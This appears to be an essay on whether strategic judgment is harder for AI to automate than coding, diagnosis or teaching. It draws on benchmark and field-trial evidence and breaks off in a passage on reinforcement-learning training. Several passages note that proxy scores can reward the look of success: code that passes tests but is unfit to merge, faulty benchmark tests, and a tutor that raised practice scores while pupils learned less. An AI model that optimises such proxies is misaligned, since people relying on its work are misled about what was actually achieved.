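# Is strategic thinking harder to automate than software engineering or medical diagnosis?

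## What is claimed, and what "harder to automate" means

Strategic judgment means choosing goals, framing problems and committing resources when outcomes are distant, uncertain and partly determined by other actors. Examples include a company deciding which market to enter, a government deciding which industry to back, and a research group deciding which question to spend the next five years on. AI systems already write working software, diagnose many illnesses accurately and tutor students one to one. People disagree about whether the same methods will automate strategic judgment or whether it is a different sort of problem.

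The difficulty view is that strategic judgment is harder in kind for AI than coding, diagnosis or teaching, and would stay harder even if AI systems had as much data, context and feedback for it as for those tasks. People who hold the parity view disagree. They can accept that AI does worse at strategy today, but they attribute the gap to scarce feedback, missing context, little effort or bad measurement.

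The difficulty view starts from an observation by Benjamin Todd. In *How not to lose your job to AI*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he lists management, strategy and research taste as "messy tasks AI struggles with", by which he means tasks that lack clear instructions and measurable outcomes. Strategy is also "long-horizon", meaning that it takes a long time to carry out and to judge. Todd thinks AI might pass most people at such work relatively soon, or might need decades, and he calls the list a moving target. He does not claim that strategy is harder in kind. Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar, does make that stronger claim. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the 2026 introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, summarises his argument that AI cannot do strategy because the way it is built ties it to past patterns.

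On the other side, Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting and decision-analysis software, argued in February 2025 that people underrate how far AI could automate high-level strategic thinking. He said AI was already making headway in software engineering, diagnosis and personalised education, and he saw no clear reason why strategy should be fundamentally harder. His case rests partly on a low opinion of human strategists. Todd and Gooen could both be right if AI struggles with strategy now because few people have worked on it and the feedback is poor, rather than because strategy is fundamentally harder.

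The idea of an artificial executive goes back to the first years of computing. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, spent part of the winter of 1942–43 at Bell Labs in the United States, where he got to know Claude Shannon, later the founder of information theory. Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing describes two occasions on which Turing talked about the machines they wanted, in a passage reprinted in Sarkar (2026), *Shannon, Orwell, and the Thinking Machine*. Once, at lunch, Turing said that Shannon wanted to feed a "Brain" with "cultural things", including music. Another time, in the executives' dining room, he announced that all he wanted was "a mediocre brain", something like the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, and explained how he would give it facts about commodity and stock prices and ask it whether to buy or sell. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar,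 Peterson and Wilde, 2026) retells the story as a single debate over lunch, in which Shannon wanted a machine of vast intellectual power, glossed as an AI scientist, and Turing wanted an AI chief executive. The two men's ambitions also overlapped a good deal. In 1977 Shannon recalled that both had dreamed of simulating the entire human brain and had thought it possible within 10 or 15 years (quoted in *Turing*, a chapter of Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of Shannon).

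Turing's joke assumed that running a telephone company takes less intelligence than doing science. Csaszar and colleagues point out that the opposite has happened, since AI systems design proteins and propose hypotheses but so far none is a chief executive. But the machine Turing described had a much easier task than a chief executive has, because someone else had already reduced the problem to "buy or sell" and later prices would show whether the answer was right.

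### What counts as strategic judgment

*Can AI Do Strategy?* finds that management scholars' many definitions of strategy share a common core, in which decision makers choose actions meant to bring about a desired future. Alfred Chandler described that future as achieving a goal, Michael Porter as occupying a valuable position, and Richard Rumelt as solving a problem. Read loosely, this core definition covers almost any purposeful act, so researchers have also tried to distinguish strategic decisions from ordinary ones.

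*What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) identifies strategic decisions by their interdependence. A strategic decision depends on other decisions the organisation is making at the same time, on the decisions of other economic actors, and on decisions at other times. A bakery chain with sixty shops that is deciding whether to open in a neighbouring country faces all three. Whether to go abroad depends on whether the chain also builds a second central kitchen. A local competitor may cut its prices when the first shop opens, and a ten-year lease signed this spring narrows what the chain can do in year four. Size is a poor test of whether a decision is strategic, since replacing every oven in the chain might cost more than the first few foreign shops but wouldn't require a strategist.

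Van den Steen's *A Formal Theory of Strategy* (2016) defines strategy by its function, as the smallest set of choices that optimally guides, or forces, the other choices. If the bakery settles on small shops in railway stations, that decision largely determines the menu, the opening hours and the size of the ovens, and the managers responsible for those details don't need to revisit it.

Neither definition covers how the bakery came to consider the neighbouring country. Csaszar (2018) argues in *What Makes a Decision Strategic? Strategic Representations* that how decision makers represent a problem is central to what makes a decision strategic, because a firm's performance depends on it. Owners who think "we need more places to sell bread" will compare countries, while owners with the same accounts who think "our customers at home are getting old" may compare the neighbouring country with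 a new kind of shop at home. Framing the problem is as much a part of strategic judgment as the final choice, and it affects every row of the table below, which splits the bakery's decision into six parts.

| Part of the decision | In the bakery's case | What could serve as a check |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | How much bread and coffee people there would buy | Sales in the months after opening |
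| Listing options | Own shops, a franchise, buying a local chain, supplying supermarkets, staying at home | Almost nothing: a good option that nobody thought of leaves no trace |
| Estimating effects | What a lower price or a station site would do to sales | A trial in a few shops, once the chain trades there |
| Choosing | Weighing growth against risk and the owners' wish to keep control | Profit over several years, with no view of the alternatives |
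| Committing | Signing leases, building a kitchen, moving managers abroad | The signed contracts, on the day |
| Revising | After a bad first year, changing the menu, waiting or leaving | Later profit, again with no view of the alternatives |

The split also helps to distinguish strategy from related activities such as forecasting, which is one part of it. A forecaster can put the chance of a recession next year at 30%, but a company's owners still have to decide what to do about it. Some researchers give prediction a larger role. Csaszar and colleagues study strategic foresight, which is accuracy in judging beforehand which course of action or venture will do better. They reason that a firm's advantage comes from either luck or foresight, and that the firm controls only foresight. If they are right, a good test of foresight tests much of what matters in strategy, though not how a firm comes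 up with its options.

Planning starts once somebody has set the goal. If the decision is to open in March, for example, a planner works out when to order the ovens. Management is running people and operations day to day, and people who also decide strategy spend much of their time on it.

Games look closer to strategy, since a chess player also faces a rival and waits a long time for the result, but the rules of chess and what counts as winning are not in doubt. Csaszar and colleagues likewise distinguish strategy from chess and protein folding, where the objective is fixed and independent facts can confirm a solution. The bakery's owners, by contrast, may disagree about whether a profitable chain they no longer control would be a success.

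A decision's label is not a reliable guide to whether it is strategic. Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger describe a taxonomy by Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony in *Assessing Key Dimensions of Strategic Decisions* (2018), their introduction to the special issue in which most of this work appeared. The taxonomy includes "hyped" decisions, which people call strategic although they are not, and "hidden" ones, which are strategic although nobody calls them so. Hiring can be strategic or not. In the same issue, Daniel Elfenbein and Adina Sterling treat a hire as strategic when it shows several of four features: it is hard to reverse, it is tied to the firm's other activities, it is tied to what rivals do, and its result is uncertain. An experiment that tests AI on "strategic tasks" may therefore be testing something else, so one has to look at the tasks themselves.

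### How language models learn

Most of the AI systems in this dispute are large language models, programs that take in text and calculate how probable each possible next word is. Shannon did a crude version of this by hand in 1948. As Sarkar reconstructs the procedure, Shannon picked a random word from a book, turned to another page, read until he found the same word, and wrote down the word after it. He then repeated the search with the new word, and so on. The result was nonsense, but it contained a run of ten words that could have come from a real sentence. Shannon used only the previous word to choose the next one. A modern model uses far longer passages, and in place of a book it has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

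Pretraining gives those numbers most of their values. The training program feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual word more probable. It repeats this over a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. The training target is always the text rather than the world it describes, although Csaszar and colleagues note that abilities resembling reasoning and abstraction appear to emerge. The training text will include plenty of case studies about retailers that expanded abroad, but records of very few of the board meetings at which they decided to do so. Todd likewise points out that no massive dataset shows every step an entrepreneur takes in building a company.

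Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards and does not need an example to copy. The model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the better ones more probable. A verifier is any procedure that tells good outputs from bad ones, such as a test suite for software, a biopsy result for a diagnosis, or an expert's score for an essay. When training moves the model towards answers that a verifier accepts, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. 80,000 Hours' later guide, *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, credits reinforcement learning with dramatic progress in maths, coding and scientific questions with known answers, and explains that this happened because a verifier can mark answers in those fields immediately.

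Some verifiers are much better than others. A test suite runs in seconds, but it misses any fault that nobody wrote a test for. A biopsy takes longer and costs more. An expert could score the bakery's expansion plan by the afternoon, but the score would measure how convincing experts find the plan. Five years of profit would be a better measure of how good the plan was, but it would be a single result, and events such as a currency crisis or a rival's bankruptcy could have affected it too.

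### Five meanings of "harder"

An AI system automates a task when it does the task to a stated standard without a person doing any part of it. A job consists of many tasks, and AI has automated the job only when it has automated all of them. Employment in a job can grow even after some of its tasks are automated. According to 80,000 Hours, when cash machines spread through American banks from the mid-1990s, the number of clerks per branch fell from 21 to 13. But branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and total employment of clerks rose for two decades before online banking reversed the trend. The number of radiologists is still growing although AI is good at routine image analysis, probably because that analysis is a small part of their work. An AI system could likewise take over the bakery's decision about the neighbouring country while the chief executive still deals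 with suppliers, staff and complaints, or it could take over most of that other work and leave the decision to her.

Whether a task is harder to automate also depends on the standard used to judge performance. Nobody can predict the exchange rate in five years with much confidence, so a task that depends on it is hard for everyone, but this alone does not make the task harder for AI than for people. It is usually more useful to compare AI with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people given the same task and information.

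People use "harder" in at least five ways. They may mean that AI will manage strategy later, that strategy takes more data or computing, that AI is less reliable at it for equal effort, that the results are harder to check, or that the work is harder to hand over.

The date when AI is first applied to a task is weak evidence of how hard the task is to automate, because a task can come late if nobody tried to automate it sooner. *Can AI Do Strategy?* suggests that AI was applied to strategy relatively late because strategy is complex. That may be true, but another reason may be that AI companies employ many programmers, sell to programmers, and put their effort where they could see results.

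The other meanings of "harder" apply to different parts of the bakery's decision. Forecasting demand in a country where the chain has never sold anything may take a lot of data on incomes, footfall and what people eat for breakfast, but the forecast is easy to check because sales figures arrive within months of opening. A language model can list thirty ways of entering a market in a minute at almost no cost, but neither the owners nor anyone else can easily tell if the best one is missing.

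Signing the lease differs again. It takes little thought, and anyone can check that it has been done. But the lease binds the company for ten years, someone has to answer for it, and a landlord or a bank may want that someone to be a person. So the owners may hand over this step last, even though it demands the least of an AI system's abilities. This is why *Can AI Do Strategy?* separates what AI can do from what organisations allow it to do, and has a separate "delegation ladder" for the latter, with four tiers from analyst to chief executive.

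The question of reliability is clearest for choosing among the options. The difficulty view is about whether an AI system, given the same files, time and money per decision that a software project would get, picks well as often, relative to capable people, as it writes good code. The other four kinds of difficulty are compatible with either view.

They are connected, though, and Todd's reasoning depends on one of the connections. He begins with outcomes that are slow and hard to measure, which make strategy hard to check. Reinforcement learning needs a verifier, so people cannot easily train a model to do a task they cannot check, and the model ends up less reliable at it. This is a sound explanation of why AI might lag at strategy, and someone who holds the parity view can accept it in full because it traces the lag to feedback.

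### What "fundamentally" adds

The claim that strategy is *fundamentally* harder means that the gap would remain even under equal conditions. Suppose a developer had records of a hundred thousand market entries, each with the papers and conversations available to the board and a trustworthy estimate of how the rejected options would have turned out. Suppose a model could also practise on these cases as often, and get feedback as quickly, as models now do with code. On the parity view, the model would then match or beat the human baseline in strategy, much as models have in other fields, while on the difficulty view it would still fall short.

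No such collection exists, and one can object that the thought experiment assumes away strategic judgment, because distance and uncertainty are part of its definition. A market entry with quick, repeatable and trustworthy feedback begins to resemble chess, and success at it would tell us little about strategic judgment.

The objection has some force, but it confuses how long a decision takes to play out with how much feedback a model can get in training. A model could learn from market entries that ended twenty years ago and then judge one whose outcome is still years away, as doctors learn prognosis from patients whose illness has run its course. The objection is stronger where old cases are a bad guide to the new one because the rival, the technology or the customers have changed in ways no record contains, so more records of the same kind would not help. A defender of the difficulty view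 has to show that such cases are very common in strategy and that people handle them better than a model trained on the same past.

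## How far coding, diagnosis and teaching have been automated

People on both sides of the dispute compare strategy with coding, diagnosis and teaching. The comparison is complicated because AI has so far automated only some tasks in each field, and some of the work people still do looks a lot like strategic judgment.

### Software engineering

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measure of progress in software. It pays skilled programmers to do a set of tasks and records how long each task takes. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a command line and work through many steps on their own. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long the model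 runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR finds the horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to each model's results. In its simplest form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives roughly 0.6 as the average β on METR's own tasks. With that value, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a four-hour horizon would finish about 35% of eight-hour tasks, and it would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 48 minutes. Anyone who wants to hand over work without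 checking it should care more about the second number than the first.

The horizon has grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4, from March 2023, managed tasks of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, managed about 12 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable, and in November it published a revised test with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

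As late as 2025, 80,000 Hours described AI as limited to software tasks of about an hour, and that part of Todd's case is now out of date. But this doesn't show that AI has mastered "long-horizon" work in his sense, because METR counts hours of labour, while most of the long horizon in strategy is waiting. The bakery's owners might spend forty hours deciding whether to enter the neighbouring country, then wait five years to find out if they were right. A model could have a horizon of several weeks by METR's measure without ever having faced a decision of that sort.

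A work week on METR's test also differs from an employee's work week. The tasks are self-contained, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code on a small set of METR's own programming jobs. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

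Factors other than length also affect how hard a task is for a model, so a model does not have an even chance at every task as long as its horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the test METR then used. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

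#### Messy tasks and other domains

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score all the tasks, none involves other agents to coordinate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. Rivals, scarce resources and mistakes with serious consequences are a large part of what makes a decision strategic, so METR's test leaves out much of what the difficulty view is about. Witkin concludes that the test provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

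That is too strong, because METR did check whether messier work held models back. Kwa, West and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, limits resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on both kinds, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. This supports the parity view only weakly, because even the messiest task had an automatic score and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *How to game the METR plot* adds that just 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and that most of these were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs, which AI companies deliberately train models to do.

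In July 2025 METR also compared horizons across fields by reanalysing existing results from nine benchmarks. Horizons for science questions, competition maths and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

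The data can't support placing strategy at the far end of this range and predicting when it will be automated. METR says its benchmarks hardly test the main skills of management. Its tasks are also easy to score, and so easy to train on. The computer-use result is another reason for caution, because models lagged far behind on those tasks even though they are also scored automatically. On one of the benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined. A fiftyfold gap can therefore come from difficulty operating an interface, and a measured gap in strategy could have a similarly superficial cause.

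METR's report of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, tests something closer to judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

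Designing a good test is a small piece of research strategy, because it involves deciding what is worth measuring, and AI is clearly worse at it than at coding. How fast AI is improving is less clear. Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before, while Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. These accounts would conflict less if the designs barely met a minimum standard but were still no use to METR. If the higher rating is right, models closed much of the gap in one year on a task with no automatic score.

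#### Flawed tests in coding

Software is considered easy to check largely because of test suites, but these are less reliable than they look. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, has 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests to check whether a solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

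Tests can also err in the other direction, by passing code that isn't ready to merge. In a small METR study from August 2025, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. It passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but a person who reviewed the passing solutions found none fit to merge as it stood. They lacked documentation, had too few tests of their own, or fell short on code quality. The model is old and the sample is tiny. Still, the result shows that even in software, the field with the best verifiers, code that works isn't necessarily good, and deciding whether it is good takes judgment.

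#### Work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research is automated. This work is messier than benchmark tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and nobody outside the company has reproduced them.

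Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but at only 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure and 25% of tasks in writing software for running models. This doesn't fit the idea that AI does best where results are easiest to check, since that software either works or doesn't. Communication tasks may be easier, or weak reports may pass as successes because there is no test for them to fail. These figures can't settle which explanation is right, and the same doubt will apply to any scoring of an AI system's strategic advice.

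In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes with 80% success, is only about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

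Part of that gap probably comes from how task length is measured. If OpenAI's staff estimate how long a task would take someone who knows the code, and METR times contractors who don't, then METR's factor of 5 to 18 would explain much of the gap and leave a difference of roughly two to seven times. Naam allows for a factor of up to ten. Either way, a model that handles a week of well-defined work can still be unreliable on 15 minutes of ordinary work inside a company, where people know things that the instructions leave out.

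A good verifier doesn't guarantee that AI will beat people either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tried AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where timing each run shows whether a change helped. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, and worked out the budget up to which an agent makes progress more cheaply than people do. For six models, that budget ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, but the contest's maintainer thought many of the AI-generated ideas weren't very original. The human estimate is rough, newer models may do better, and the agents started from a record that volunteers had already improved 78 times. Still, good ideas about what to try next were scarce in this contest, and timing the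 runs didn't provide them.

#### From code written to software released

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 developers who knew their projects well. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now far out of date. In a more recent pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent up to eight hours speeding up a training script with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it shows that models are getting more useful but not how much they help overall.

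Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Reviewing and testing may have become the bottleneck, some of the extra code may be worthless, or the effects may take longer to appear. The lack of a matching rise in downloads also suggests that writing code was never the main obstacle to making something people want. Someone still has to decide what to build, which is a large part of strategy for a software company.

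People in software still set goals, supply context, review the output and take responsibility for it. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgment, software quality and planning experiments, and that their work can need substantial correction even when it appears finished.

### Medical diagnosis

The most impressive results in diagnosis come from written cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tested a system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system began with a short summary of the patient and could then request further details and order tests, each at a price, from a second model that held the full case file. It had to decide when it had enough information to name the disease.

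Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80% of cases at an average cost of about $2,400 in tests, and 85.5% when set to aim for accuracy regardless of cost. A group of 21 experienced doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20% at about $3,000. OpenAI's o3 model on its own got 78.6%, but its tests cost about $7,850 per case. In the cheaper setting, then, MAI-DxO's main contribution was deciding which tests were worth ordering, a choice about committing resources under uncertainty that AI made well.

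The doctors were at a disadvantage because they could not look anything up or ask a colleague, and they were generalists facing cases the journal had chosen for their difficulty. None of the patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, although much of a family doctor's skill lies in recognising that most headaches are nothing serious. The journal also prints cases with known answers, so the test leaves out patients whose illness nobody ever identified.

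In two randomised experiments, language models did better at diagnosis on their own than the people using them did. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 members of the British public to work out what might be wrong in ten medical scenarios. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so in little more than a third of cases at best, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Those using the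 models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several.

The models in both experiments are now old. The second result is still relevant to strategy, because a patient who describes symptoms badly is much like a company that can't say what its problem is. In a written case, someone has already described the problem.

#### Trials with patients

One of the largest field studies of a language model in ordinary care took place at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. An AI system checked clinicians' notes as they typed and flagged likely mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the system. Independent doctors reviewed the records of a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where clinicians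 had the AI.

Patients' own reports were less conclusive. Later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the study. The main result depends on doctors' opinions of written notes, because most of these cases had no biopsy to settle them. A clinician examined the patient and made the decision in every visit, so the study supports using AI to catch clinicians' mistakes but provides little evidence on whether AI could replace them.

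Breast screening offers a stricter test because missed cancers eventually become apparent. MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their X-rays read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each image for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, with a very similar rate of false alarms.

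Finding more cancers isn't automatically good, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of "interval cancers", which appear between screenings and include those the radiologists missed. Lång's group reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that, after two years of follow-up, there were 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it. This shows that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse, but not that it was better. MASAI is among the strongest evidence for AI in medicine, and a radiologist still looked at every image.

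#### When a diagnosis can be checked

Diagnosis is only partly checkable. If a doctor suspects a tumour and takes a biopsy, a laboratory can confirm or reject the suspicion within days. But a doctor who sees nothing suspicious orders no biopsy, so a missed tumour stays hidden, sometimes for years. Many illnesses also clear up on their own. A patient diagnosed with a viral infection who recovers after a week may have had something else, and neither the patient nor the doctor will find out. Other mistakes go unnoticed because patients move away, change doctors or die without an autopsy.

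Old records have the same gaps. A developer who trains a model on a hospital's files often uses an earlier doctor's opinion as the right answer, so a model that matches it perfectly will repeat the doctor's errors. MASAI avoided this problem by following every woman for two years, whatever the radiologist had concluded. It needed over a hundred thousand participants because interval cancers are rare. Medical researchers can run such trials because they have very many similar patients. The bakery is considering only one neighbouring country, and it has no comparison group of bakeries that stayed in their home market.

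### Teaching

Students have made large gains in some trials of AI tutors. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 194 Harvard students in an introductory physics course. Half the students learned one topic at home with an AI tutor while the others learned it in a well-run interactive class, and the groups swapped for the next topic. Median gains with the tutor were more than twice those in class, and students typically spent less time on the lesson. But teachers had chosen the topics, written the problems and given the tutor worked solutions to prevent mistakes. Students were tested straight after the lessons, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered months later.

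A larger trial, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), found that AI can raise pupils' practice scores while they learn less. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school practised maths with plain GPT-4, with a version that teachers had set up to give hints and withhold answers, or with only their notes and textbook. Plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. The pupils then sat an exam without any help. Those who had used plain GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as those without AI.

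A developer who used practice scores to train the two products or choose between them would have judged both successful, even though one did harm and the other brought no measurable benefit. It was fortunate that the closed-book exam revealed this within the same session, because the outcome schools care about takes much longer to appear. The harm went away when teachers designed the hints, which shows that some of the expertise came from the teachers.

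Other trials keep a human tutor involved. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave some of 900 tutors live suggestions from an AI system while they taught 1,800 pupils. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial by Google and the education company Eedi with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. An AI model wrote the messages, and a human tutor approved each one before the pupil saw it. The tutors approved 76.4% of them with almost no changes. Pupils then solved 66.2% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. The difference is uncertain because the trial was so small, but the model was doing most of the tutoring.

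#### Learning that lasts

These trials all measured learning soon after the lesson, which can be misleading even when no AI is involved. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone on a course the same exam. Students of less experienced professors tended to do better in introductory calculus but worse in the follow-on courses. Professors who raised marks in their own course also got better ratings from students. Promoting professors based on either those marks or those ratings would therefore have rewarded some whose students did worse in later courses.

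Feedback on lasting learning is noisy as well as slow. A pupil's results at eighteen depend on family, health, friends and dozens of teachers, so the effect of one good tutor at thirteen is hard to detect. People also disagree about the goal, since some parents want high marks and others want a child who enjoys reading. In these respects teaching is closer to strategy than to programming. The success AI tutors have had suggests that slow feedback and contested goals are not enough to put a field beyond AI's reach.

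Teaching repeats the same tasks more often than strategy does. Schools teach fractions to millions of children every year, so researchers can randomly split a thousand of them into groups and average out the noise. Researchers can also break the subject into small steps with known answers and train a model on those, though they are an imperfect guide to what matters. Teachers still choose what to teach, notice when a child has stopped trying, keep order and get to know families, and no trial described here tested an AI system on those parts of the job.

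### The three fields beside strategy

Coding, diagnosis, teaching and strategy each include some tasks that are easy to check and some that are hard to check, so the evidence rules out a neat division between strategy and the other three. On several counts, coding differs from teaching at least as much as teaching differs from strategy. Much of the work that the trials left to people involves choosing goals and defining the problem, which are also the hardest parts of strategy to check. Supporters of the difficulty view can take this as a sign of a real limit, but on the parity view it may only reflect the order in which companies collected data and built verifiers. The clearest difference between strategy and the other fields is that people can rarely repeat a strategic decision under similar conditions.

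| | Software engineering | Diagnosis | Teaching | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Seconds for tests, months for design faults and users' reactions | Days for a biopsy, years for a missed cancer, sometimes never | Minutes for a quiz, years for lasting learning | Months for sales, years for profit, never for the rejected options |
| Clarity of goal | High once someone has specified the program | High for naming a disease, lower for choosing a treatment | High for a set exercise, disputed for education as a whole | Often disputed, and part of the decision itself |
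| Cost of error | Usually low before release, since programmers can undo changes | High for the patient | Low for each lesson, but it can build up unnoticed | High, and often hard to reverse |
| Availability of data | Vast public stores of code with its history | Many records, though private and with earlier doctors' errors in them | Plenty of exercises and answers, few long-term records of pupils | Few comparable cases, and little on how people decided |
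| Part people still do | Choosing what to build, supplying context, reviewing | Examining patients, deciding on care, taking responsibility | Setting aims, motivating pupils, running the class | Framing the problem, choosing, committing and answering for the result |

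## The argument from scarce and slow feedback

Because people can rarely repeat a strategic decision under similar conditions, they get few chances to find out which decisions were good. This matters for AI because much of its recent progress has come from training on scores. The best argument that AI will lag at strategy runs as follows:

1. AI improves fastest at tasks where a verifier can score its outputs cheaply and often.
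2. Real outcomes score strategic choices rarely, late and with a lot of noise.
3. No substitute for real outcomes scores strategic choices well enough to train on.
4. So AI will improve more slowly at strategy than at coding, diagnosis or teaching.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about substitutes, because developers train on substitutes in coding too, such as a test suite in place of what users will think of the program. The argument's conclusion also covers only the speed of improvement, while the difficulty view needs a gap that would remain under equal conditions.

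### The training loop on a coding task

Suppose the bakery chain wants a small program that takes the opening hours of its sixty shops and returns the hours when all of them are open. A developer who wants to use this task for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards writes the instructions and perhaps twenty tests, each with some opening hours and the right answer. Training then goes like this:

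1. The training program gives the model the instructions, and the model writes 16 solutions. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. The training program runs every solution against the tests, which takes seconds. Say that 4 solutions pass all the tests and get a reward of 1, while 12 fail at least one and get 0.
3. It subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each solution's own reward. The solutions that passed now have +0.75 and the ones that failed have −0.25.
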